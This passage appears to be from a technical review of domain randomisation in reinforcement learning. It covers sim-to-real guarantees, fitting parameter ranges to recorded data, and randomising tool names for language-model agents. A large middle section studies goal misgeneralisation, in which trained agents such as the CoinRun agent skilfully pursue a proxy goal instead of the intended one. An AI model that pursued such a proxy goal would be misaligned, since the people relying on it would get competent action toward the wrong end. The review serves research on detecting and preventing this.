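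These limits describe growth over very long episodes and are of little use for short ones. With ten environments, D = 10 and a constant factor of 1, the second limit falls below the largest possible loss only after about 1.7 million steps, whereas Peng and colleagues' episodes on the real arm lasted 200 steps.

A realistic simulator has infinitely many environments, because parameters such as friction can take any value in a range. For this case, Chen and colleagues also assume that the randomised policy earns similar returns in environments close to the real one. The main part of the limit still grows roughly with √H, but it is divided by the probability of drawing such an environment. Very wide ranges make this probability tiny. If an environment is close only when each of ten parameters lies in the correct fifth of its range, the probability is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

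### Fitting the ranges to recorded data

Recordings of the real system can show which values are plausible before training starts. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) analyses this approach and improves Chen and colleagues' limit for clearly different environments, which now grows with log H instead of (log H)³.

The data are N recorded steps, each consisting of a state sᵢ, an action aᵢ and the next state sᵢ′. The method fits a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ over the simulator's parameters ξ by maximising

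Σᵢ log E_{ξ∼N(μ,Σ)} [ P_ξ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ) ]

Here Σᵢ sums over the recorded steps. The formula favours parameter values under which the recorded movements were likely. The simulator then draws its training values from the fitted distribution.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that the mean converges to the true parameters ξ*, and the spread to zero, as the amount of data grows. Their main assumptions are:

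- The true parameters are among those the simulator can represent, and the recorded steps are independent samples from the real system.
- The simulator's probabilities are bounded and change continuously with the parameters, and the search covers a bounded set of distributions.
- Every candidate distribution gives each recorded step at least some fixed positive probability.
- Only the true parameters, with no spread, reproduce the real behaviour in the situations that the data cover.

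Under these assumptions, the chance that the estimate is off by more than any given amount goes to zero. If the log-likelihood also changes at a limited rate as μ and Σ change, the estimate converges with probability 1.

The theorems do not show how many recordings are needed to keep the loss of return small. Their proof shows that the chance of misjudging the average log-likelihood by a given amount falls exponentially with the number of recordings, N, but it does not derive a rate for the return. The proof of another result limits the extra loss over H steps to 2H²Δ if the real and fitted probabilities of the next state differ by a total variation distance of at most Δ. For 100 steps and Δ = 0.001, that limit is 20 points out of a possible 100.

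The recordings must also contain events that the property affects. If the arm never touches the puck, the recordings contain no information about the puck's friction, so many distributions fit them equally well. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the estimate then approaches this set of distributions, but not necessarily the true one.

With unlimited data, the method ends up with a single setting and no randomisation, so the agent no longer needs to infer anything. This works only if the real system stays as it was in the recordings. For example, a policy trained for one exact puck would have had no practice adjusting to the packet of crisps.

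Danesh and colleagues train several critics and widen the randomisation ranges step by step until the critics agree closely enough about the recorded data.

### When the simulator lacks the right physics

Both sets of guarantees assume that some setting of the simulator matches the real system. This assumption fails if the simulator leaves out an effect. For example, if a real motor gets weaker as it turns faster and the simulated one does not, no choice of mass or friction will make the simulator match the real system.

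He and Xu describe this kind of problem in a 2018 experiment by Tan and colleagues with a four-legged robot. Randomising the dynamics was not enough for the policy to transfer, so the researchers had to improve their model of the motors first, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. In 2019, another team replaced the motor formula in its simulator with a trained network, and the resulting policies worked on a real four-legged robot without further training.

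Akkaya and colleagues also improved their simulator before relying on ADR. The joints in each simulated finger had bent by roughly equal amounts, while those in the real fingers bent one after the other. Adding tendons and pulleys to the model and adjusting it to match recorded movements improved performance significantly.

### Invariant or adaptive?

When the best action depends on a hidden property, the agent's representation should adapt to that property rather than stay invariant to it. In the puck example, the scene looks the same before the first and second pushes, but the robot's features should differ because by the second push it has learned which push to use. A penalty that made the features equal for both tables would remove this information. It is a good sign if a classifier can predict the friction from the agent's memory, but if it can predict the wall colour, the agent may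 be using a spurious cue.

A designer can find out which kind of representation an agent needs by training three policies in the same randomised simulator. One receives the true value of the property, one has a memory and must infer the value, and one has neither the value nor a memory.

- If all three do equally well, a single policy suits every value and the agent can ignore the property.
- If the policy with the true value does best and the one with memory comes close, the agent needs to adapt and can do so from experience.
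- If the policy with the true value does best and memory does not help, the agent may be unable to infer the value in time, or training may have failed to teach it how. A sensor, a narrower range or a cautious policy may then work better.

The effect of hiding a property depends on how widely it varies as well as on which property it is. A single policy may work when mass varies by 10% but not when it varies tenfold.

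In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) tested such a narrow range in the robot simulator Gazebo, where a drone had to balance a pendulum. They multiplied the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, with new values every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with random values, the policy trained this way earned an average reward of 643, compared with 440 for a policy trained with fixed values.

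The difference is too large to come from the choice of test episodes, but its cause is unclear. The fixed policy had averaged 428 in training, so the random physics did not visibly lower its score. The randomised policy had averaged only 398 in training, which Haridevan and colleagues attribute to more conservative learning. They did not compare policies with and without memory, so the drone may have adapted to each set of values or learned one policy that worked for all.

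## Can agents trained on random layouts still learn the wrong goal?

An agent can learn to navigate any layout and still head for the wrong place if going there earned it nearly as much reward in training. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes whose walls change every episode, but the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse cannot memorise a route, so it has to learn to find its way. But going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese, and changing the walls doesn't help training distinguish the two goals. If someone later puts the cheese in the middle of a maze, the mouse may navigate well but go past the cheese to the empty corner.

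This is goal misgeneralisation. Reaching the cheese is the true goal, and reaching the corner is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earns nearly the same reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from a failure of capability, where the agent gets stuck or acts at random. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than an incapable one.

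They also suggest that an agent can learn the wrong goal only if two conditions hold. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with reward in training but not afterwards. Random layouts help to meet the first condition.

### Four games

Langosco and colleagues trained agents that learned the wrong goal in modified Procgen games. The levels were procedurally generated, but each game had a regularity during training that the researchers removed for the test.

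| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with coloured shapes | A yellow line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the yellow gem 89% of the time |
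| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the last game, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce, but when they are plentiful, half of them are useless and detours to collect the extra ones delay the reward.

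Training on more levels does not solve the CoinRun problem. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, far more than agents need to become competent at the game, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.1% of them, only slightly more often than a policy that kept moving right, with or without jumping, which collected it in 55.5% because the coin often lay in its path. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

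Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates of future reward for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value reaching the end wall, so even interpreting the critic correctly would not have revealed what the agent would do.

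The team also tested the published CoinRun network in which earlier researchers had found neurons that respond to coins. The agent controlled by this network also ran past the coin unless it happened to bump into it. A network can therefore have a feature that detects an object without the agent pursuing that object.

### How often and how far must the goal move?

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels made the agents far less likely to miss it and run to the end, and moving it more often helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe moving the coin in 2% of levels as preventing goal misgeneralisation, but Langosco and colleagues claim only a large improvement.

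Agents can learn to find the coin without seeing it everywhere in training. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), agents that had seen coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could also find coins in the rest of it.

The maze required more randomisation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and trained agents with larger and larger regions. As the region grew, the agents did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This may be because heading for the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese when the region is small.

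### Why rare exceptions may not be enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain mathematically how an agent can learn the proxy goal even when some training levels contradict it. They sort levels into two types:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen amount C.

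A level is non-distinguishing when the cheese is in the corner, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else that the mouse can reach, the level is distinguishing, because the mouse can go straight to the corner, stay there and earn nothing.

Real training never finds a perfect policy. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and β the larger share after training. Theorem 1 covers the case

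α ≤ ε

It proves that training might then find a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in the new levels and falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Take a policy that always pursues the proxy goal.
2. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition.
3. In distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, because no return is above 1 or below 0.
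4. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε.

If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 reward on average. Training that gets only within 0.02 of the optimum could stop at this policy. In new mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, the same mouse could earn nothing.

The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Following the wall marker could earn an agent more reward than looking for the cheese, but going to the corner never does. The corner is a risk only because training is imperfect and a network may learn "go to the corner" more easily than "go to the cheese".

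### Minimising the worst regret

The average hides rare failures, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a different objective. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is its shortfall from the best possible return there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected return. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the worst possible distribution of levels, Λ:

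min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best return on every distribution of levels, including the one it encounters after training. The policy observes which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has zero regret. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on the worst distribution, and so on every other distribution too.

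A mouse that ignores the cheese fails this test no matter how rare the exceptions are, because one maze is enough. If the cheese is a few steps away, the mouse could earn nearly 1 but earns 0, so its regret in that maze is nearly 1.

Training on the levels where the agent gets the least reward can fail, because some mazes have walls all around the cheese and every policy gets zero reward there. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this objective in their corner task, such mazes made up about 80% of the chosen levels in most runs, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Choosing levels with high regret avoids this problem, because regret is the gap between the best policy's reward and the agent's, and that gap is zero when even the best policy gets nothing.

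The guarantee holds only if someone or something can find and produce the distinguishing levels, and the reward is correct in them. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole level. If important parts are hidden, there may be no policy that is optimal in every level, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

### Three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in random mazes of 13 × 13 squares, where each square had roughly a 25% chance of being a wall.

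- *Cheese in the corner.* The mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which lies in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and in a random place in distinguishing ones.
- *Cheese on a dish.* The cheese usually lies on a dish, and both can be anywhere. In distinguishing levels they are apart. Taking the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes for the dish loses the cheese.
- *Keys and chests.* The mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens. Most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

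The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They trained agents for 200 million steps, or 400 million in keys and chests, then tested them on 256 distinguishing levels.

Plain domain randomisation, which draws every level from the fixed mixture, needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing to succeed in the corner task and in keys and chests, but only about 1% in the dish task. The agents that failed still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they used their skills to pursue the wrong goal, reaching the corner, taking the dish or collecting unnecessary keys.

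These thresholds depend on how prominent the proxy is in what the agent observes. The mouse observes a stack of grids, each marking one kind of thing. The researchers marked the cheese in one grid and the dish in six identical ones, to make the dish easier to learn. With only one grid for the dish, plain randomisation was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare.

Longer training should reduce ε and therefore, by Theorem 1, should help, but it helped only a little. In the dish task with 0.1% distinguishing levels, plain randomisation gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not make plain randomisation as robust as most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

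### Searching for revealing levels

Those regret-based methods are a form of unsupervised environment design, in which a program chooses the training levels and adapts its choices as the agent learns. Dennis and colleagues introduced the regret-based version in 2020. An adversarial program searches for the levels with the highest regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance, and the agent trains on them until its regret there shrinks.

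No program can search every maze, so the two algorithms in these experiments keep a store of 4,096 promising levels. The first, a form of prioritised level replay (PLR), alternates between two activities:

1. It draws new levels from the usual mixture, runs the agent in them without training, estimates its regret and keeps the levels with the highest estimates.
2. It trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their estimates.

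The second algorithm, ACCEL, also makes a dozen small random edits to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and stores the edited levels if the agent's regret in them is high. In the main experiments, an edit could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL had to find its first distinguishing levels by chance before it could make more of them by editing.

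Both algorithms need a value for the best possible return in a level. The researchers tried calculating it exactly, for example from the shortest path to the cheese, but this is possible only in simple environments. They also tried using the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

In the corner task, every combination of algorithm and estimate prevented the failure with 1% distinguishing levels, a tenth of what plain randomisation needed. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. At that share, only about one in 390 batches of 256 levels contains a distinguishing level, so ACCEL's edits must have multiplied the few that appeared. PLR with the estimated best return was the least robust combination overall.

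When the researchers allowed edits that could move the cheese away from the corner, ACCEL succeeded even if the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. But the edits supplied the missing variation, so this success still depended on someone deciding beforehand that the cheese's position could change.

The extra search roughly doubled the running time and did not make the agents perfect. The researchers tested some policies from the corner task in a single maze, with the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn, and found that otherwise robust policies failed at some of them.

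### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In the keys and chests environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain randomisation. The agent rarely achieved a good result in the distinguishing levels, where chests are scarce, so its best result so far was a poor estimate of the best possible result.

Suppose the best possible return in a distinguishing level is 2.9, but the agent has never earned more than 1.2 and currently averages 1.1. Its true regret is 1.8, but the estimate is 0.1. In an ordinary level, it has once earned 2.7 and averages 2.2, which gives an estimate of 0.5. The program therefore keeps the ordinary level and discards the distinguishing one, which the agent most needs to train on. ACCEL then makes the mistake worse by filling its store with edited copies of ordinary levels.

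Later work has improved these estimates but has not tested them on goal misgeneralisation. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) studied mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, and only a few require the key. The older estimates tended to miss these few. The new estimate is high when the critic expected a high return at some point in an episode and the agent then did worse. A level can therefore score highly even when the agent earns nothing, for example if the agent comes within sight of the goal and then wanders off.

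PLR performed very poorly in the key mazes with the older estimates, but with the new estimate it was the best of the existing methods. Mead and colleagues got better results with a program that builds each maze while the agent explores it, which lets the program learn which additions the agent struggled with. This method's advantage grew in larger mazes, but training took about four times as long.

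It is uncertain whether the new estimate would help a mouse that always goes to the corner. The estimate relies on the critic, and in CoinRun the critic ignored the coin. The method also scores any level the agent has never solved as zero, to avoid impossible mazes. A mouse that never reached cheese outside the corner would never solve a distinguishing level, so the program could discard those levels. Random exploration may prevent this by occasionally taking the mouse to the cheese.

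Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, try to make the search more efficient. Their program uses the agent's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels to choose a limited number of training levels. They also did not test for proxy goals. Since they generate the evaluation levels at random, a rare kind of level might be missing from that set as well.

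All these methods assume that the agent receives the correct reward in levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without that reward. Their CoinRun agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and no reward, and a proprietary algorithm produced two guesses about what the original reward had been for, roughly "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". A person could then choose between the guesses by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent collected 71.7% of moved coins. An agent that pursued the average of both guesses, with no human choice, collected 65.4%. The method still needs levels in which the two goals require different behaviour.

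### Colour or shape?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if the goal moves around freely. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agents a new 8 × 8 maze in every episode, with a goal object such as a red cross. The walls changed, but the goal's colour and shape did not, so training did not favour any one of "go to red things", "go to crosses" or "go to red crosses" over the others.

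The 12 possible goals combined three colours with four shapes. The researchers trained one agent on each goal, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal, for a total of 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents. To see what the agents had learned, the researchers placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had been trained to reach, and tested all 276 pairs for 100 episodes each.

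The agents could have behaved erratically with unfamiliar pairs, but their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two objects with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and an object that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% probability. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This figure measures how consistent the agent's preferences were, not whether they matched the designer's intention.

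Shape tended to influence the agent's choices more than colour. Training on a first goal still influenced the agent after it had trained on a second, even when the two goals had nothing in common. If the goals shared a feature, the agent became more attracted to that feature and learned less about the new one.

Brown and Young built a model that explains these effects. In a simplified version, an object's score is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Training raises both values equally until the goal's score reaches a fixed target, say 8.

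| Training so far | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Blue cross, then red diamond | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, red already contributes 4 points when training on the red diamond begins. Only 4 more are needed, and half of those go to red. The agent would now choose a black cross over a black diamond, although its latest goal was a diamond.

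In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. The researchers fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze. When they fitted it only to agents with one goal, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two goals better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the differences.

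The preference for shape seems to contradict Langosco and colleagues, whose agent followed colour 89% of the time. To investigate that result, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one of the image's colour channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. For instance, yellow contains green and red does not, so a network that relied on the green channel would detect a yellow gem and miss a red line. Repeating the training with a different random seed could change the preference.

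Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed and used a single type of network, although their many combinations of goals partly make up for this. They found that those agents tended to follow shape, but this may not hold for networks in general. A designer cannot rely on either preference.

### Randomising what the goal goes with

Randomisation removes only the cues that it varies, and only if it varies them often enough. If the maze walls change but the cheese always sits in the same corner, the corner remains a good cue for the mouse. Moving the cheese often enough removes that cue, but the mouse still cannot tell whether it should follow the cheese's colour or its shape.

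Designers therefore have to identify what always accompanies the goal, as well as what the agent should ignore. If the goal is any piece of cheese, they can vary the cheese's colour so that the agent can't rely on it. If the goal is specifically yellow cheese, randomising the colour would teach the wrong task, so they can instead add white cheese and yellow objects that aren't cheese, and reward neither.

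In the three maze tasks, agents trained with plain randomisation needed about 1% to 10% of levels to separate the goal from the proxy, so designers have to measure the share their own agent needs. They can do this with a separate test set in which the goal is apart from each suspected proxy, provided they also record where the agent goes when it misses the goal. Judged by success rate alone, Armstrong's standard CoinRun agent would have seemed to be looking for the coin more than half the time.

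## Does the method work for agents that read symbols or text?

Randomising names and labels can help agents that read symbols or text, much as randomising textures helps agents with cameras. In several experiments, networks trained with varied symbols handled unfamiliar ones better than networks trained with fixed symbols. But unlike wall colours, words usually mean something, so randomising names can also remove information the agent needs.

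### Shuffled labels

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tested random relabelling with symbols that had no meaning to lose. Their experiment involved classification, not reinforcement learning. They turned a standard collection of handwritten digits into many different tasks by changing each picture x and its label y:

(x, y) → (Ax, ρ(y))

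The random matrix A mixes the pixels, and the random permutation ρ shuffles the ten labels, so every image of a 3 might be labelled 7. Each task has its own A and ρ, which stay fixed throughout the task.

The network was a transformer, the kind used in language models. It read up to 99 labelled pictures from one task and then predicted the label of the next picture. Its weights did not change during the test, so any improvement had to come from the examples it had just read.

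Its behaviour depended on how many tasks it had trained on. With few tasks, it memorised them and gained nothing from the examples. With more, it used the examples to recognise which training task it was in, but this did not help with new tasks. It needed at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network to learn from the examples in new tasks as well.

This ability also carried over to other kinds of picture. After training only on digits, the transformer correctly labelled 62% of pictures of clothing once it had read 99 examples. A network trained on those 99 examples in the ordinary way labelled 51% correctly, and guessing would give 10%. With colour photographs of animals and vehicles, however, the transformer reached only 19%.

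With full randomisation, where all permutations were equally likely, the network made almost no progress for about 35,000 steps, and then its error fell sharply. Using the same permutation in part of each training batch removed this delay, and the network still learned the general method.

### Random decision problems

*Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning by multiplying the agent's observations and actions by random matrices. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) randomise the whole problem in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*. Their generator, AnyMDP, creates decision problems with up to 128 numbered states and five actions, and draws the transition probabilities and rewards at random. State 17 in one problem is unrelated to state 17 in another, so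 the agent must learn each problem by trial and error.

The network learned by imitation. It read long records of play in many problems and had to predict the best action at each step, which a program had calculated. In one experiment, the researchers varied the number of problems but kept the total number of records at 128,000. They measured how far the network's prediction error fell as it read more of a record.

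| Training problems | Largest fall in error, training problems | Largest fall in error, new problems | Steps needed for an 80% fall, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Over 81.0% | 17.9% | Never reached |
| 1,000 | Over 65.4% | 38.0% | Never reached |
| 10,000 | At least 86.6% | 84.4% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | At least 84.5% | At least 84.8% | 5,100 |

On problems it had already seen, the network trained on 100 problems needed 880 steps to reach an 80% fall, compared with 5,200 for the network trained on 128,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network with few training problems only has to recognise which one it is in, whereas one with many has to learn each problem from experience. A short test on familiar problems could therefore make the less general network look better.

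The researchers also tested two networks on standard tasks that their generator had not produced. One was trained on AnyMDP and the other on Garnet, an older generator of random problems. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of the best policy.

| Exercise | Trained on AnyMDP | Trained on Garnet |
|---|---|---|
| Walking along a cliff | 100% | 63% |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 99.8% | 75.1% |
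| Crossing a slippery frozen lake | 79.5% | 31.3% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 73.4% | 0% |
| Finding a goal in a dark room (10 × 10) | 91.7% | 75.6% |

Both networks had trained on random problems, so the kind of randomness made a large difference. In AnyMDP, random actions are very unlikely to reach valuable states, so agents benefit from exploring systematically. Garnet's problems are easier. The agents could practise each exercise for up to 10,000 episodes, so these scores are not zero-shot results. The researchers also had to adjust the rewards to guide the agent and divide the pendulum's continuous motion into 60 states.

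### Generated reasoning problems

Language models can train on generated problems too, if a program can check the answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 generators with adjustable difficulty, for subjects such as algebra, logic and games. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 environments, including one where the model has to sort a list by reasoning instead of running a sorting program.

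According to *TRON* (2026), such collections provide useful training beyond that from fixed sets of maths problems. This alone is weak evidence that variety causes transfer, because a model might improve just from practising reasoning for longer. A better test would vary only the number of generators and hold the amount of training constant, much as Wang and colleagues did with their decision problems.

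### When labels mean something

The shuffled digit labels had no meaning for the network, but a language model has already learned what "positive" and "negative" mean. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) replaced such labels with arbitrary ones. A model might be given several film reviews labelled "foo" or "bar", with no instructions, and have to infer from them how to label the next.

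The researchers trained existing models this way on 22 datasets, using about 30,000 different symbols, and tested them on 11 new tasks. The table shows average accuracy when the prompt also contained instructions. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model size (parameters) | Meaningful labels, before | Meaningful labels, after | Arbitrary labels, before | Arbitrary labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
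| 8 billion | 63.9% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 58.2% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% | 75.5% | 57.0% | 71.4% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% | 84.4% | 70.7% | 80.0% |

All three models improved with arbitrary labels, but the smallest got worse with meaningful ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the arbitrary symbols and lost some of its prior knowledge. Training on only one or two datasets also tended to reduce accuracy with meaningful labels.

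The researchers then swapped the labels, so that "positive" marked the negative reviews. Symbol tuning raised the models' accuracy at following the swapped labels by 26 to 34 percentage points, but on average they still did little better than chance, so they had not learned to ignore what the words usually mean. Accuracy rose with the share of arbitrary labels in the training data, which suggests that those labels, and not just the extra training, caused the improvement.

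### Renaming an agent's tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a search function. Its interface lists each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The name is irrelevant by the bisimulation test, because the tool does the same thing whatever it is called.

Agents trained with one fixed interface can still depend heavily on the names in it. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents trained on recorded demonstrations. In a simulated online shop, one agent's score fell from 61.2 to 4.4 or less when the researchers renamed its actions. In a set of household tasks, training on demonstrations raised another model's success rate from 46% to 51% with the original names, but lowered it from about 50% to 37% with new ones.

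Models trained by reinforcement learning may depend less on tool names than models trained on demonstrations. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) replaced the name of a map-search tool with a meaningless code. A model trained on demonstrations kept 69% of its original accuracy, while one trained by reinforcement learning kept 93%.

In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) tested an agent that used two actions in the online shop, "search" and "click". Renaming them "find" and "press" should be harmless, because the new names describe the same actions, but the agent's score fell from 78.9 to 5.5. After training to behave consistently under different names, it scored 76.0 with "find" and "press". The researchers also tested a harmful change, swapping the original names so that each suggested the other action. With the names swapped, the agent scored zero both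 before and after this training.

Random names can also remove information the agent needs. If one tool deletes files, another archives them, and neither has a description, then an agent that sees them renamed "function_01" and "function_02" can't tell which one deletes files before trying them. This is Jakobi's problem of a base set that is too small.

Meaningless tool names can slightly reduce accuracy even when the descriptions are good. Two models that Tajdini and colleagues had not trained each lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy when neutral codes replaced the tool names. A designer can limit the damage by randomising names freely but rewording descriptions only in ways that keep their meaning, as *AdaReasoner* (2026) does.

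Two studies compared supervised training with and without random names. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Hammer* that randomising the names in more of the training examples slowed learning on the benchmark used for training but improved results on a different one. In *ToolPRM* (2025), randomising some names raised average accuracy only from 84.9% to 85.6%.

### Reinforcement learning with varied tools

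Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, applied domain randomisation to tool use. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 examples with altered requests or tools, and compared it with one trained the same way on unaltered examples. The table shows accuracy on variations of 199 test tasks.

| What changed in the test | Fixed training | Varied training |
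|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Typing errors and rewording | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Distracting extra tools | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading names or details of cost and speed | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Errors when a tool runs | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Varied training did not reduce accuracy on the original tasks, and it helped most with misleading names and details. It did not help with extra tools, although the training included them. It also improved results when tools returned errors, which is more surprising because no tool had failed in training. Zhou and colleagues attribute this improvement to persistence. After an error, the model trained on varied examples gave up without making another tool call in about 240 cases, compared with 380 for the other model.

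Transfer to new kinds of change was only partial. Accuracy on misleading names and details was 23.0% when the researchers left them out of the varied training, compared with 30.3% when a training set of the same size included them.

Tajdini and colleagues ran a similar experiment with two models. In the varied training, they gave every tool a neutral code, shuffled the order of the tools and added a worse copy of each one, such as a slower version. They then tested the models on changes that were absent from training, including typing errors and new tools that were cheaper or faster than the familiar ones. The next table shows accuracy with the original set of tools and average accuracy after these changes.

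| Training | Names in the test | Smaller model, original tools | Smaller model, after changes | Larger model, original tools | Larger model, after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Original | 73.3% | 40.6% | 84.8% | 76.4% |
| Fixed | Neutral codes | 70.7% | 49.5% | 84.6% | 73.4% |
| Varied | Neutral codes | 74.0% | 54.2% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Varied, with consistency penalty | Neutral codes | 74.9% | 56.1% | 85.0% | 80.7% |

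The smaller model improved from 40.6% to 54.2%. Hiding the names in the test accounts for 8.9 points of that gain, and varied training for the other 4.7. The larger model needed varied training, because with fixed training, hiding the names in the test reduced its accuracy.

The consistency penalty resembles the one that Slaoui and colleagues used for colours, but it compares the model's choices instead of its features. In its simplest form, it is

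Σₐ p̃(a) · log( p̃(a) / p(a) )

Here p(a) is the probability of choosing tool a under one set of names, and p̃(a) is its probability under another. If the model chooses between two tools with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under the first set, and 0.6 and 0.4 under the second, the penalty is 0.31. The penalty is zero if renaming does not change the probabilities. It added only 1 to 2 points to average accuracy after the changes. The researchers trained each version once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

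Some of their other tests show that a model easily learns to use a cue the designer has not randomised. When training added a single similar tool and did not shuffle the list, the smaller model learned to rely on position. When asked to use the cheaper of two equivalent tools, it succeeded 70.8% of the time if that tool was listed first and 16.5% if the more expensive one was.

Training with neutral codes did not teach the model to ignore familiar names. In a test where a new tool was cheaper than the familiar one, the smaller model trained with the consistency penalty succeeded 60.5% of the time with neutral codes and 28.7% with the original names. Its robustness therefore depended on a program that replaced the names before the model saw them.

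The evidence is weakest for long tasks. In simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, the larger model with varied training and the consistency penalty lost the least reward when the tools changed. But the model with fixed training and the original names earned more before and after the changes.
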